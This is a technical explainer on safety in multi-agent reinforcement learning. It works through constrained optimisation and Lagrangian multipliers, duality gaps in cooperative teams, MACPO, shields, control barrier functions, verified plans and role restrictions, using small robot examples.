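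In a simulation of insulin treatment, the correct reward gave priority to reducing health risks. EARS scored 0.84 there, while a reward the model wrote directly from the same detailed description scored 0.21. EARS did not solve the traffic problem, where it scored only 0.20 for balancing speed and safety. A language model made the comparisons in these tests.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well the reward functions ranked existing runs, but did not use the functions to train new policies. The runs came from policies trained on the correct reward, so they probably did not include the unusual behaviour that a faulty reward might encourage. A reward function could rank all 500 runs correctly and still reward a robot for going back and forth in front of a machine.

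## When is a constraint better than a penalty?

A constraint is usually better than a penalty when designers know how many violations they can accept but not how much reward to subtract for each one. They set a limit, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty until the agents stay within it. In theory, a single agent learning alone can still earn as much reward as the limit allows. The method can fail for a team whose members make random choices independently, and even when it works, the limit holds only on average.

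### Limits and weights

Constrained optimisation keeps the cost of violations separate from the task reward. If J(π) is the average task reward under the joint policy π, C(π) is the average cost and d is the limit, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The cost can be anything the designers can measure, such as collisions per shift or battery charge per delivery, and each requirement can have its own cost and limit. A Markov game with these costs and limits added is called a constrained Markov game.

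Designers can often justify a limit more easily than a weight. A factory manager may know that two collisions per hundred deliveries are acceptable, but nobody could have predicted how many collisions would remain under the smart factory's collision penalty of 0.4. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) argues that choosing weights by hand can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because a weight has no simple relation to how well the final policy meets the requirement. The right weight also depends on the circumstances. If twice as many robots share the floor, the old penalty may allow far more collisions, while the limit still matches what the manager wants.

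A penalty is better when a violation has a known price. If the factory pays a fixed rate for the robots' electricity, designers should subtract the bill from the reward. A limit could make the robots save electricity even when using more would earn more than it costs.

Sometimes no fixed penalty leads to the best policy. Suppose a robot can take a fast route past an office or a slow route around it. The fast route has a reward of 1 and a noise cost of 1, the slow route has neither, and the limit on the average cost is 0.3. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so it does best by taking the fast route on 30% of its trips. With a penalty of w for each noisy trip, it instead maximises

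p · (1 − w)

| Penalty w | Best policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always fast | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Any mixture | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Above 1 | Always slow | 0 | 0 |

Even with a penalty of exactly 1, the robot has no reason to choose 30% rather than 80%. A mixture like this makes sense for noise or wear, which people can tolerate in moderation, but not for a rule that the robot must never break.

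### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the agents maximise

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

1. Choose a starting value for λ, often zero.
2. Train the agents with the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of each step.
3. Measure their average cost, C.
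4. Replace λ with λ + β(C − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size β determines how fast the multiplier changes.
5. Return to step 2.

The multiplier rises while the agents exceed the limit and falls while they stay below it. Suppose β is 0.3 and the robot learns the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. A round on the fast route raises the multiplier by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and a round on the slow route lowers it by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

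| Round | Multiplier | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0, 0.21, 0.42, 0.63, 0.84 | Fast |
| 6 | 1.05 | Slow |
| 7 | 0.96 | Fast |
| 8 and 9 | 1.17, 1.08 | Slow |
| 10 | 0.99 | Fast |
| 11 to 13 | 1.20, 1.11, 1.02 | Slow |
| 14 | 0.93 | Fast |
| 15 | 1.14 | Slow |

Round 16 starts at 1.05, like round 6, so the pattern repeats. The robot takes the fast route in three of every ten rounds, which is the right share, but no single round produces the right policy. If the designers keep only the last policy, the robot will either always make noise or never earn anything.

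They can avoid this by saving the policy from every round and choosing one at random for each trip. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) analyses a version in which the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. *The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games* applies a similar idea to agents with separate rewards. Each value of the multiplier defines a new game between the agents, and the successive solutions together form a Nash equilibrium that changes over time.

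A multiplier that starts at zero also lets agents learn the task before they face a large penalty, much like the staged scheme in the smart factory. But here the measured violations determine the penalty, so designers don't have to choose its final size or the episode in which it takes effect. If the task subsumes the requirement, the multiplier falls back to zero once the agents have learned the task well enough, and the constraint no longer affects their training.

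### Why the method works for one agent

Researchers judge the method by the duality gap. For a given multiplier λ, D(λ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian L(π, λ) that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never lower than the highest reward that any policy can earn within the limit, because any policy that respects the limit has C(π) − d ≤ 0, which makes its L at least as high as its reward. The method searches for the multiplier that minimizes D(λ), and the duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the highest reward within the limit.

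For the robot with two routes, the values of L are

always fast: 1 − 0.7λ

always slow: 0.3λ

D(λ) is the larger of the two. It is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.3. The best policy within the limit also earns 0.3, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every single-agent problem that meets two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must stay strictly below every limit, which is called Slater's condition. The main steps of the proof are:

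1. Describe each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.
2. The agent's total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. If one set of frequencies lies halfway between two others, so do its reward and its cost.
3. For any two policies, there is a third policy whose frequencies are exactly halfway between theirs, and the same is true of any other mixture.
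4. Raising the limit therefore brings diminishing returns. On a graph of the best reward against the limit, the curve never bends upwards, so a straight line can touch it at any point without crossing it. The slope of that line is the multiplier.

The theorem covers all possible policies, but real agents are limited to those their neural networks can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that this limit need not matter much. If a network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε in every state, its frequencies differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 20ε for a discount factor of 0.95. This shows that a good network exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

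The theorem also assumes that the environment always follows the same probabilities. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that have to stay within their limits in the worst of several possible environments, for example because a robot's motors may wear out. They found a problem with only two states and two actions in which the gap is positive even for a single agent. Their method doesn't use multipliers. In a grid world and a simulated car on a hill, it did better than a method that ignored the uncertainty and could exceed the limits in the worst case.

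### Two robots and a crate

With several agents, the third step of the proof can fail. Suppose two robots each choose whether to lift a crate. If both lift, they deliver the crate but strain their motors. If only one lifts, the crate doesn't move and the strain is just as high.

| Robots that lift | Reward | Strain |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The limit on average strain is 0.5. If the robots can see the same coin toss, they lift the crate together on heads and don't lift it on tails. The average reward and average strain are then both 0.5.

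Without a shared signal, each robot has to decide independently. If the first lifts with probability p and the second with probability q, the average reward is pq. They avoid strain only when neither lifts, so they have to

maximise pq subject to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) ≤ 0.5

The robots do best when each lifts with the same probability, p = q = 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29. Their average reward is then only about 0.086, because most of the strain comes from one robot lifting alone.

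The Lagrangian method can't detect this loss. For any multiplier, the highest value of L belongs to a policy without randomness:

both lift: 1 − 0.5λ

neither lifts: 0.5λ

The larger of the two is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.5, so the duality gap is about 0.5 − 0.086 = 0.41.

If every round finds the best joint policy, training alternates between rounds in which both robots lift and rounds in which neither does. Designers can still use the saved policies if they draw one round at random and have both robots use the policies from that round, because the shared draw replaces the coin toss. If each robot draws its own round, each lifts half the time, independently of the other. The average reward is then 0.25 and the average strain is 0.75, well above the limit.

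Other researchers had already found such gaps in a class of games that includes teams with a shared reward. Chen and colleagues prove that cooperative teams with independent policies can have a positive gap, and give an example where it is 3/4. They also show that the gap is positive exactly when every policy that is best for a fully coordinated team requires the agents to link their random choices.

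Independence also makes the problem harder to solve. For one agent, or for a team without limits, algorithms can find the best policy in time that grows moderately with the problem's size. For a team with limits, requiring agents to choose independently produces equations that multiply unknowns together, and Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm that always solves such problems efficiently.

They also prove a bound on how far the Lagrangian method exceeds the limits. The bound shrinks with more training, but only down to twice the duality gap. As printed, the bound adds up the excess of each round's policy separately, so a quiet round can't offset a noisy one. This seems too strong. The robot with two routes has a duality gap of zero, yet exceeds its limit in three of every ten rounds however long it trains. The bound is safer to use for the average over all rounds.

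### Theorems that disagree

Two papers appear to contradict this result. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, claim that the gap is zero for cooperative teams whose agents see only part of the state. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), by the same researchers, repeats the claim and builds a training method on it. These papers allow different policies than the earlier result does, which explains part of the disagreement.

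| Work | What an agent can base its choice on | Random choices | Claimed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternain and colleagues | The current state | One agent only | Zero |
| Chen and colleagues | The current state | Independent | Can be positive |
| Khan and Subramanian | Everything it has observed and done so far, and the time | Independent | Zero |

When a task repeats, it helps if agents can base their actions on the time. If the robots handle a crate every hour, they can lift it together in even hours and leave it in odd hours. Their average reward and average strain are then both 0.5, without a coin toss. Agents that see only the current state can't do this unless the state includes a clock.

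But if the robots handle just one crate and nothing happens afterwards, the time and their past observations don't help. Khan and Subramanian state that the agents have no common randomness, and the crate example meets their other conditions. The best reward is still 0.086 and the Lagrangian value still 0.5, so the theorem can't be correct as stated.

The error seems to be in treating the set of independent policies as convex, that is, as containing every mixture of its members. "Both lift" and "neither lifts" are independent policies, but an even mixture of the two requires a shared coin toss. If the agents can all observe a suitable random signal before they choose, their policies include such mixtures and the argument works.

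Designers can often provide such a signal easily. Robots can share a clock, or load the same list of random numbers before a shift, and then need no communication while they work. The signal must also be available during training so that agents can learn to use it.

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two of the best-known methods for training teams of agents with limits. One of them, MAPPO-Lagrangian, adds a changing multiplier to MAPPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the agents' action probabilities in small steps. The multiplier apparently started at 0.78 in the experiments. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method is easy to implement, needs less computing time on most of the difficult tasks and depends less on the starting value than other Lagrangian methods, but it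 doesn't guarantee that agents respect hard constraints.

The other method, MACPO, checks the limit whenever it changes a policy. It updates the agents one after another:

1. Estimate from recent episodes how small changes to the first agent's network would affect the team's reward and cost.
2. Make the change that promises the most reward, provided that the predicted cost stays within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one.
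3. If no such change exists, make one that reduces the cost instead.
4. Repeat for the next agent, taking into account how the earlier agents have changed.

If g describes the effect of the network's weights θ on the reward and b their effect on the cost, step 2 solves

maximise g·Δθ subject to C + b·Δθ ≤ d and distance(old policy, new policy) ≤ δ

The researchers set δ to 0.0065 in one group of simulations and to 0.001 in another.

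The order of updates matters because the agents share the limit. Suppose the average cost is 0.4, the limit is 0.5, and each of two robots could get more reward by working faster, which would add 0.1 to the cost. If both speed up at once, the cost rises to 0.6 and breaks the limit. If they update in turn, the first raises the cost to 0.5, and the second can't speed up without exceeding the limit.

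Small steps help to prevent the first agent from using the whole strain allowance. In the crate example, suppose both robots start by lifting 20% of the time, which earns 0.04 with a strain of 0.36. If the first robot could change its policy freely, it would raise its probability of lifting to 37.5%. The reward would then be 0.075, but the strain would be at its limit, so the second robot could not lift more often. If the robots take turns making small changes, they can get a reward closer to 0.086. But if neither robot lifts at the start, neither can increase the reward by lifting alone, so MACPO has no basis for changing either policy.

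In theory, MACPO improves the reward and respects the limits at every update. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes that the version for neural networks doesn't guarantee this for every episode, because it relies on samples and approximations. For the simulations with 1,000-step episodes, Gu and colleagues list 16,000 steps per update, or about 16 episodes. To see how large the sampling error could be, suppose a team's cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 4 and the limit is 10. The average of 16 episodes then has a standard error of 1, so a team with a true average cost of 11 would appear to meet the limit about one time in six.

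Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots, in tasks such as putting a peg in a hole with two arms, and compared them with three methods that had no limits. None of the five used a fixed penalty, so the comparison can show what limits add to ordinary training, but not whether an adjustable penalty does better than a well-chosen fixed one.

### Choosing between reward and cost

Chen and colleagues propose a method that has no multiplier and so avoids the duality gap. Before each update, it checks the limits in random order. If the team exceeds a limit by more than a set tolerance, all the agents change their policies to reduce the quantity being limited. Otherwise, they change their policies to increase the reward. In the crate example, robots that start with equal probabilities should settle near 0.086, the best result they can reach without a shared signal.

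This method has its own error, which depends on how much the agents' actions interact. The error disappears only if the values of the reward and the costs can be split into separate parts for each agent, much as VDN assumes. They can't be split this way in a task such as lifting a crate together.

Two small examples show that neither method is always better. In the first, each of two agents has to choose one of its actions about a quarter of the time. The Lagrangian method exceeds a limit in every round, while the method without a multiplier comes close to the best policy. In the second, the Lagrangian method finds the best policy in a single round. If the two agents' probabilities of choosing their first action initially add up to 1, the method without a multiplier never meets the limit, because each update preserves that sum. Chen and colleagues' simulations agree with both results. Designers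 with the resources could therefore train a team with each method and compare the measured costs.

### A multiplier for every agent

A Lagrangian method normally needs a central party to add up the whole team's costs. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Kahe and Kebriaei (2024) instead let each agent keep its own estimate of the multiplier. At every step, each agent averages its estimate with those of its neighbours, then raises or lowers it according to its own measured cost. Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the estimates converge to the same value, and that the team meets its limits if this value ends up strictly between the lowest and highest the algorithm allows. In practice, a multiplier stuck at its maximum is a sign that the agents are still exceeding the limit.

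The test used five simulated producers that all aimed to maximise their total profit. Each chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The limit amounts to a maximum average price of 3.75. The estimates converged and agreed with each other, and the average cost stayed close to the limit.

The experiment didn't test producers without a limit, so it isn't clear how much difference the limit made. Demand varied between ten levels. By the paper's formulas, producers that maximised their immediate joint profit would set a price of about 3, already below the maximum, at the six levels where the price responds most to output. The limit would matter only if the market spent much of its time at the lowest levels. The agents also need a lot of information, because each has to observe the state and what all the others produce.

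### Oscillation

Agents and multipliers can keep reacting to each other without settling. In the example with two routes, suppose the robot changes its probability p gradually instead of learning the best policy in every round. Both quantities then change at a rate that depends on the other:

rate of change of p = 1 − λ

rate of change of λ = p − 0.3

At the solution, p = 0.3 and λ = 1, neither value changes. From any other nearby point, p and λ circle the solution forever. The robot takes the fast route too often, the multiplier rises, the robot switches to the slow route, and the multiplier falls again. If the algorithm updates both values at once in steps of size η, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps until p reaches 0 or 1.

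Kahe and Kebriaei deal with this by changing the multiplier much more slowly than the policies. After 10,000 steps, their learning rate is 0.001 for the policies but 0.00025 for the multipliers, and the ratio between them keeps growing. The agents therefore learn under an almost constant penalty. But a slow multiplier allows more violations early in training. The robot with two routes spends five rounds above the limit before it first tries the slow route when β = 0.3, and 48 rounds when β = 0.03.

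A changing multiplier also makes the agents' value estimates wrong, just as any change of reward does. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the penalty changes these values in a way that is easy to model. If V is the expected future reward under a given policy and V_c is the expected future cost, the combined value is

V − λV_c

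If agents learn V and V_c separately, they can recalculate the combined value as soon as λ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, without waiting for the change to spread through their estimates. This removes the error caused by the new penalty, but V and V_c still change as the agents change their behaviour.

### What an average leaves out

A team can meet a limit on its average cost and still do very badly on some shifts. If the limit is 0.3 collisions per shift, nine shifts without a collision and one with three meet it exactly. Chen and colleagues mention alternatives from other researchers, such as limiting the cost of each step as well as the total, or limiting the probability of a violation.

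Many algorithms also discount costs the same way they discount rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a collision at step 50 counts for only 0.077 of a collision at the start, so 13 collisions at that step count about as much as one at the start. Designers who care equally about all collisions should limit the undiscounted average cost, as Kahe and Kebriaei do.

Costs may also be averaged over agents. A team of five robots averages 0.2 collisions per robot whether each robot has 0.2 or one has 1 and the others have none. Setting a separate limit for each robot prevents one robot from having all the collisions, but training then has to adjust five multipliers instead of one.

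With a limit of zero, Slater's condition fails because no policy can have a negative number of violations, so the theorem for single agents no longer applies. The multiplier also can't fall, because the measured number of violations is never below the limit. Suppose random exploration continues to cause an average of 0.02 violations per round. With β = 0.3, the multiplier rises by 0.006 per round, or by 6 over 1,000 rounds. It can eventually become so large that the agents avoid the task. Designers can set a small positive limit instead, but then they are treating a hard constraint as a soft one.

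In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) argue that most methods for training safe teams limit only the discounted total cost and therefore can't ensure safety at all times. They add that many methods ignore states from which a violation is unavoidable. A robot that needs two metres to stop and is one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, so its cost is still zero, but nothing it does can prevent the collision.

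## What can be guaranteed by restricting actions or roles?

Designers can guarantee that agents never enter a forbidden state, even during training, by blocking every action that could lead there. This requires a correct model of the environment and a rule that a program can check against states and actions. Blocking actions doesn't guarantee that agents make progress, since robots that never collide may also never get through a doorway. Roles also restrict actions, but they make agents safe only if the people who write the rules for each role have thought of every situation.

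### From a rule to a filter

A shield checks the agents' actions before they take effect and replaces any that would break a formally stated rule. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) adapts single-agent shields to teams. In its example, two robots are in a corridor of six cells. The blue robot is in cell 3 and the orange one is in cell 4, and each can move left, move right or stay.

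1. The designers write the rule in temporal logic. If □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or", the rule is □¬(same cell ∨ colliding moves). Colliding moves include two neighbours trying to swap cells.
2. A program translates the rule into an automaton, the kind of state diagram that logic-based rewards also use.
3. The designers build a coarse model of the environment. In the corridor, it only has to show how each pair of moves changes the distance between the robots.
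4. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game between the environment and the shield. It then finds the winning region, which contains every state from which the shield can keep the robots safe forever, whatever the environment does.
5. If the robots' chosen moves lead to a state in the winning region, the shield lets them through. Otherwise, it substitutes safe moves, changing as few robots' actions as possible.

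If blue stays and orange moves left, both end up in cell 3. The shield makes orange stay as well and gives it a penalty of 1, so orange can learn from the correction.

The winning region leaves out states from which a violation is unavoidable, as in the earlier example of a robot too close to a wall to stop in time. A shield would have made the robot brake before it got that close.

The model can leave out everything that doesn't affect the rule. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that rescue teams could build such a model from low-resolution satellite images. The robots would still have to learn how to get around the actual terrain.

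### Tests with two and four agents

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on four grid maps. They trained two agents to reach separate targets over 1,000 episodes using CQ-learning, a method in which agents consider each other only where conflicts arise. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps without a shield | Collisions without a shield | Steps with a central shield | Steps with factored shields |
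|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 0.40 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 0.20 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 0.90 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 0.30 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

Agents using either kind of shield had no collisions. On three maps, the central shield also led to shorter routes, possibly because the agents no longer wasted training on unsafe moves. Larger collision penalties were less reliable. With these penalties, agents that learned independently still collided, and on two maps they stopped trying to reach their targets.

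A central shield covers every combination of the agents' actions, so it quickly becomes too large to compute. Eight agents with six actions each, as in the smart factory, have 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) joint actions in every state. On the grid maps, the researchers could not build central shields for more than two agents.

Factored shields instead divide the floor into regions, each with its own shield. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, orange requests to leave one shield and join the other. If either shield blocks the request, orange stays in cell 4, and no other robot may enter that cell until orange has left.

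In two navigation tasks with four agents, agents with factored shields never collided during 20,000 training episodes, while agents without shields collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. In the second task, however, the agents without shields earned more reward, so the paper's claim that shields don't compromise the quality of learned policies is too strong.

### Promises between agents

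Factored shields still have to coordinate while the agents are working. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) instead gives each agent its own shield and requires no communication once the shields are built. Its example is a line of ten cars that must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres apart.

A car can control its distance to the car in front, but it can't stop the car behind from hitting it. After such a crash, it stops and can no longer control its distance to the car in front. So no separate shield can guarantee safety for a car in the middle of the line.

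The solution is to start with the last car. It has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it won't hit the car ahead. That car's shield relies on this guarantee and provides one of its own, and so on up the line. In the case studies, this cut the time to compute the shields from hours to seconds. People have to supply the guarantees, and the dependencies must not form a circle.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows agents to depend on each other in a circle. Its basic example is like two robots at a doorway with room for one. Entering is safe for either robot only if the other waits. If each robot has a separate shield, that shield has to account for anything the other robot might do, so it permits only waiting, and neither robot can enter. If robot 2 promises always to wait,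 robot 1's shield can let it enter.

A program accepts a set of promises only if together they imply the team's rule and every combination of permitted actions leads to a state where all agents can still keep their promises. Several sets may pass. During training, another program tries them out and chooses more often those that bring the team more reward. It switches sets only between episodes so that the proof still holds.

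Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. Without promises, a door could close behind the runner, so the runner's shield keeps it out. With promises from the two holders, the runner can cross. In three of the six environments, no separate shields existed for the chosen rule. In the other three, promises increased the reward and brought it closer to that of a centrally controlled team with a shield.

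### Shields for uncertain facts

When a robot does not know whether the next cell is free, a probabilistic shield can use the estimated probability that each action is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a single-agent version that multiplies the probability of choosing each action by the probability that it is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

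Suppose a robot enters a cell 80% of the time and waits 20% of the time. Entering is safe with probability 0.5, and waiting is always safe. The shield multiplies each action's probability by its probability of being safe, which gives 0.4 and 0.2, so the shielded robot enters two thirds of the time. Its risk per decision falls from 40% to about 33%, which is still far from a guarantee of safety. The shield also usually looks only one step ahead, because calculating the probabilities for longer sequences takes much more computation.

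### Robots that move continuously

For robots that move smoothly rather than from cell to cell, designers can use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The filter permits only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −κh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and κ is a positive number that the designers choose. The closer the robots are to danger, the more slowly they may approach it.

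Suppose two robots drive straight towards each other and must stay at least 1 metre apart. If D is their distance in metres, then h = D − 1. Their closing speed is the rate at which D shrinks, so it can be at most κ(D − 1). With κ = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

If both robots want to drive at 2 m/s when they are 5 metres apart, their closing speed would be 4 m/s. The filter chooses the permitted speeds closest to those, 1 m/s each. The spare distance always takes at least about 1.4 seconds to halve, so it never reaches zero.

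The example assumes that the robots can change speed instantly. If they need 2 metres to stop from their current closing speed, the designers also have to subtract that distance from h. The guarantee also assumes that both robots obey the filter. If a person pushing a trolley at 2 m/s takes the place of robot 2, robot 1 has to reverse at 1 m/s when the trolley is 3 metres away, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it.

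Including a barrier function in training doesn't have the same effect as using it as a filter. Brorholt and colleagues describe a method that uses the training loss to encourage agents to satisfy a similar condition, called a barrier certificate, but they note that this doesn't guarantee safety.

### Verifying a plan before training

Shields suit rules that agents must never break. Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, developed a method for limits on risk, such as a 10% chance of damage during a mission. It is called Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and has four stages:

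1. Designers list the team's goals, costs and safety limits.
2. They build an abstract model that includes only what affects these requirements. A room with hundreds of positions may become a single state.
3. A program called PRISM checks the model mathematically and finds plans that offer the best available compromises, for example between risk and battery use.
4. The designers choose a plan that stays within the limits and remove all actions that go against it. The agents then learn the details, such as how to move within each room, using an ordinary learning algorithm.

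In three of Riley's tests, simulated robots had to visit every patrol point in a nuclear plant three times. In the fourth, agents collected flags from a building with surveillance cameras, and the risk was the chance of detection.

| Test | Team | Limit on risk | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 patrol points | Two identical robots | 10% | About 7% throughout training |
| 6 patrol points | Two identical robots | 20% | 10% to 15% at the end, depending on the algorithm |
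| 11 patrol points | Two light robots and one with radiation protection | 20% | Mostly 8% to 15% |
| 9 rooms with flags | Three identical agents | 30% | Varied, but never above 30% |

Without the restrictions, robots on the first map repeatedly exceeded the limit, although radiation damage lowered their reward. The restricted robots kept less battery charge until about episode 200 of 300, then improved sharply.

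Riley measures risk by adding up the probabilities of damage or detection. Three exposures with a 10% risk each count as 30%. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so the sum slightly overstates the risk. Designers also have to limit how often robots use a permitted route, because a robot that enters the same radiation zone too many times exceeds the risk limit even if it never uses a forbidden door.

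The guarantee holds only if the abstract model is correct. If a corridor is twice as radioactive as the model assumes, a team could obey every restriction and still exceed the limit. Riley's extension handles this case by verifying a corrected model and reusing what the agents learned about unchanged parts of the plan. If PRISM finds no plan within the limits, the designers know not to deploy the team.

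### Assigning roles

On the map with 11 patrol points, the verified plan also divided the work, sending the protected robot almost exclusively to radiation zones and giving the lighter robots the longer journeys. Designers can also assign roles directly, as Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) do in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their framework, MOISE+MARL, adds roles and goals from an existing model of organisations to agents' training.

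A role lists the actions an agent may choose, given what it observes now and what has happened so far. Each rule has a hardness between 0 and 1. At 1, the agent can choose only the listed actions. At 0.8, it must choose from the list 80% of the time and can choose any action the rest of the time. In the paper's formula, an action outside the role also incurs a penalty, multiplied by 1 minus the hardness. Goals only change the reward, adding a bonus when an agent's recent behaviour contains a sequence that marks a goal as achieved.

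Soulé and colleagues also measure organisational fit, which is how closely a team's behaviour resembles a set of stable roles and goals inferred from that behaviour. A program groups agents whose histories share long sequences of observations and actions, and treats each group as a role. It treats situations that successful agents commonly reach as goals.

The researchers tested the framework in four environments, with hardness set to 1. In three of them, they also tested a simpler framework with roles but no explicit goals.

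| Environment | Reward without roles | Reward with roles only | Reward with roles and goals | Fit without roles | Fit with roles only | Fit with roles and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Overcooked | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Cyber-defence | 162.4 | not tested | 188.9 | 0.45 | not tested | 0.83 |

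Roles alone increased the reward only slightly, so most of the improvement probably came from the goals, which give agents more frequent feedback, much like the separate task rewards in the smart factory. The reported rewards may include the bonuses for goals, in which case part of the increase doesn't reflect better performance on the task.

Violations fell to zero in all four environments, from between 7.1% and 12.3%. This is expected with a hardness of 1, because agents can't choose actions their roles don't allow. Soulé and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias, since they designed the roles to cover every observation the agents could make. On a real factory floor, an agent might encounter a situation its role has no rule for.

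A high fit means that the agents behave consistently, which can help people understand the team, but the team may still be unsafe. For example, two robots that always block the same door in the same way could have a very high fit.

### Two robots and one exit

Ritz and colleagues object that a filter on individual actions may prevent collisions but gives agents no incentive to coordinate, so robots that need the same exit could become deadlocked. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an exit cell that has room for one, and a robot that enters is gone by the next step. The filter makes both robots wait whenever both try to enter. If both always try, they stay there forever without breaking the collision rule.

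The objection holds for a filter added to finished policies, but agents trained with the filter in place can learn to take turns. Suppose each robot earns 1 for leaving and loses 0.1 per step. If both keep trying for 50 steps, each loses 5. If robot 2 lets robot 1 go first, robot 1 earns 0.9 and robot 2 earns 0.8. The task reward therefore gives them a good reason to take turns, although it doesn't determine who goes first. They could also both learn to wait. Identical policies can make a team fair on average, but they are a disadvantage here if the robots also have identical observations, because both then make the same choice.

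The experiments offer some support for this reply. On the four grid maps, an episode ended only when both agents had reached their targets, and agents with a central shield took an average of between 2 and 10 steps more than the minimum. But the agents still chose random actions 5% of the time during these tests. With five actions, a robot that would otherwise always try to enter does something else on 4% of steps. The chance that exactly one of two such robots enters is

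2 × 0.96 × 0.04 ≈ 7.7%

per step, so chance would end the deadlock after about 13 steps on average. The same robots could be stuck permanently once designers turn off exploration. Riley's flag collectors also got in each other's way in the first rooms early in training, but they later learned to collect all seven flags in the verified plan.

The smart factory is further evidence that agents can learn to complete tasks despite a filter. Its simulator blocks moves into full cells or where there is no path, and the agents still finished their tasks in most experiments. However, the factory doesn't test this deadlock, because its exit can hold the whole team.

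Priority rules can break the deadlock without any learning. The central shield designed by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues does this indirectly. When both robots try to enter, it needs to change only one robot's action, so the other gets through. Separate shields can guarantee that robot 2 waits until robot 1 has left, but if robot 1 breaks down beside the exit, robot 2 waits forever. A low-priority robot may also never leave if others keep arriving, so a queue in order of arrival is usually better than a fixed ranking. When two robots meet head-on in a corridor, one has to reverse, and a filter that can only stop robots can't make it do so.

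**Liveness conditions** require that something good eventually happens, such as every waiting robot leaving. The shields described here enforce safety rules, whose violations can be recognised after a finite number of steps. A robot that has waited for 1,000 steps might still leave on the next one, so its wait has not yet violated the liveness condition. Adalat and colleagues' logic can express "wait until robot 1 has left", but it can't require robot 1 to leave.

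Designers can set a deadline instead. "Leave within 20 steps" is a safety rule, because a robot that hasn't left after 20 steps has definitely broken it. The shield then needs a counter for each robot. With 21 possible values per counter, eight robots have about 38 billion (21⁸) combinations. If only one robot can leave per step and all eight arrive together, no shield can enforce a deadline shorter than eight steps.

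Riley's method includes progress in the verification. The plans found with PRISM had to have the robots visit every patrol point three times, which ruled out waiting forever. This guarantees that a successful route exists in the abstract model, but the robots still have to learn to follow it.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Central shield | The team never enters a forbidden state | A correct model, and one component that can observe the whole state and change every agent's action |
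| Factored shields | The same | The same within each area, and communication when agents cross a border |
| Shields with promises | The same | A correct model, shields that make every agent keep its promises, and enough observation for each agent to work out its permitted actions |
| Control barrier function | The robots keep their minimum distance | Accurate measurements and a correct model of movement, including braking |
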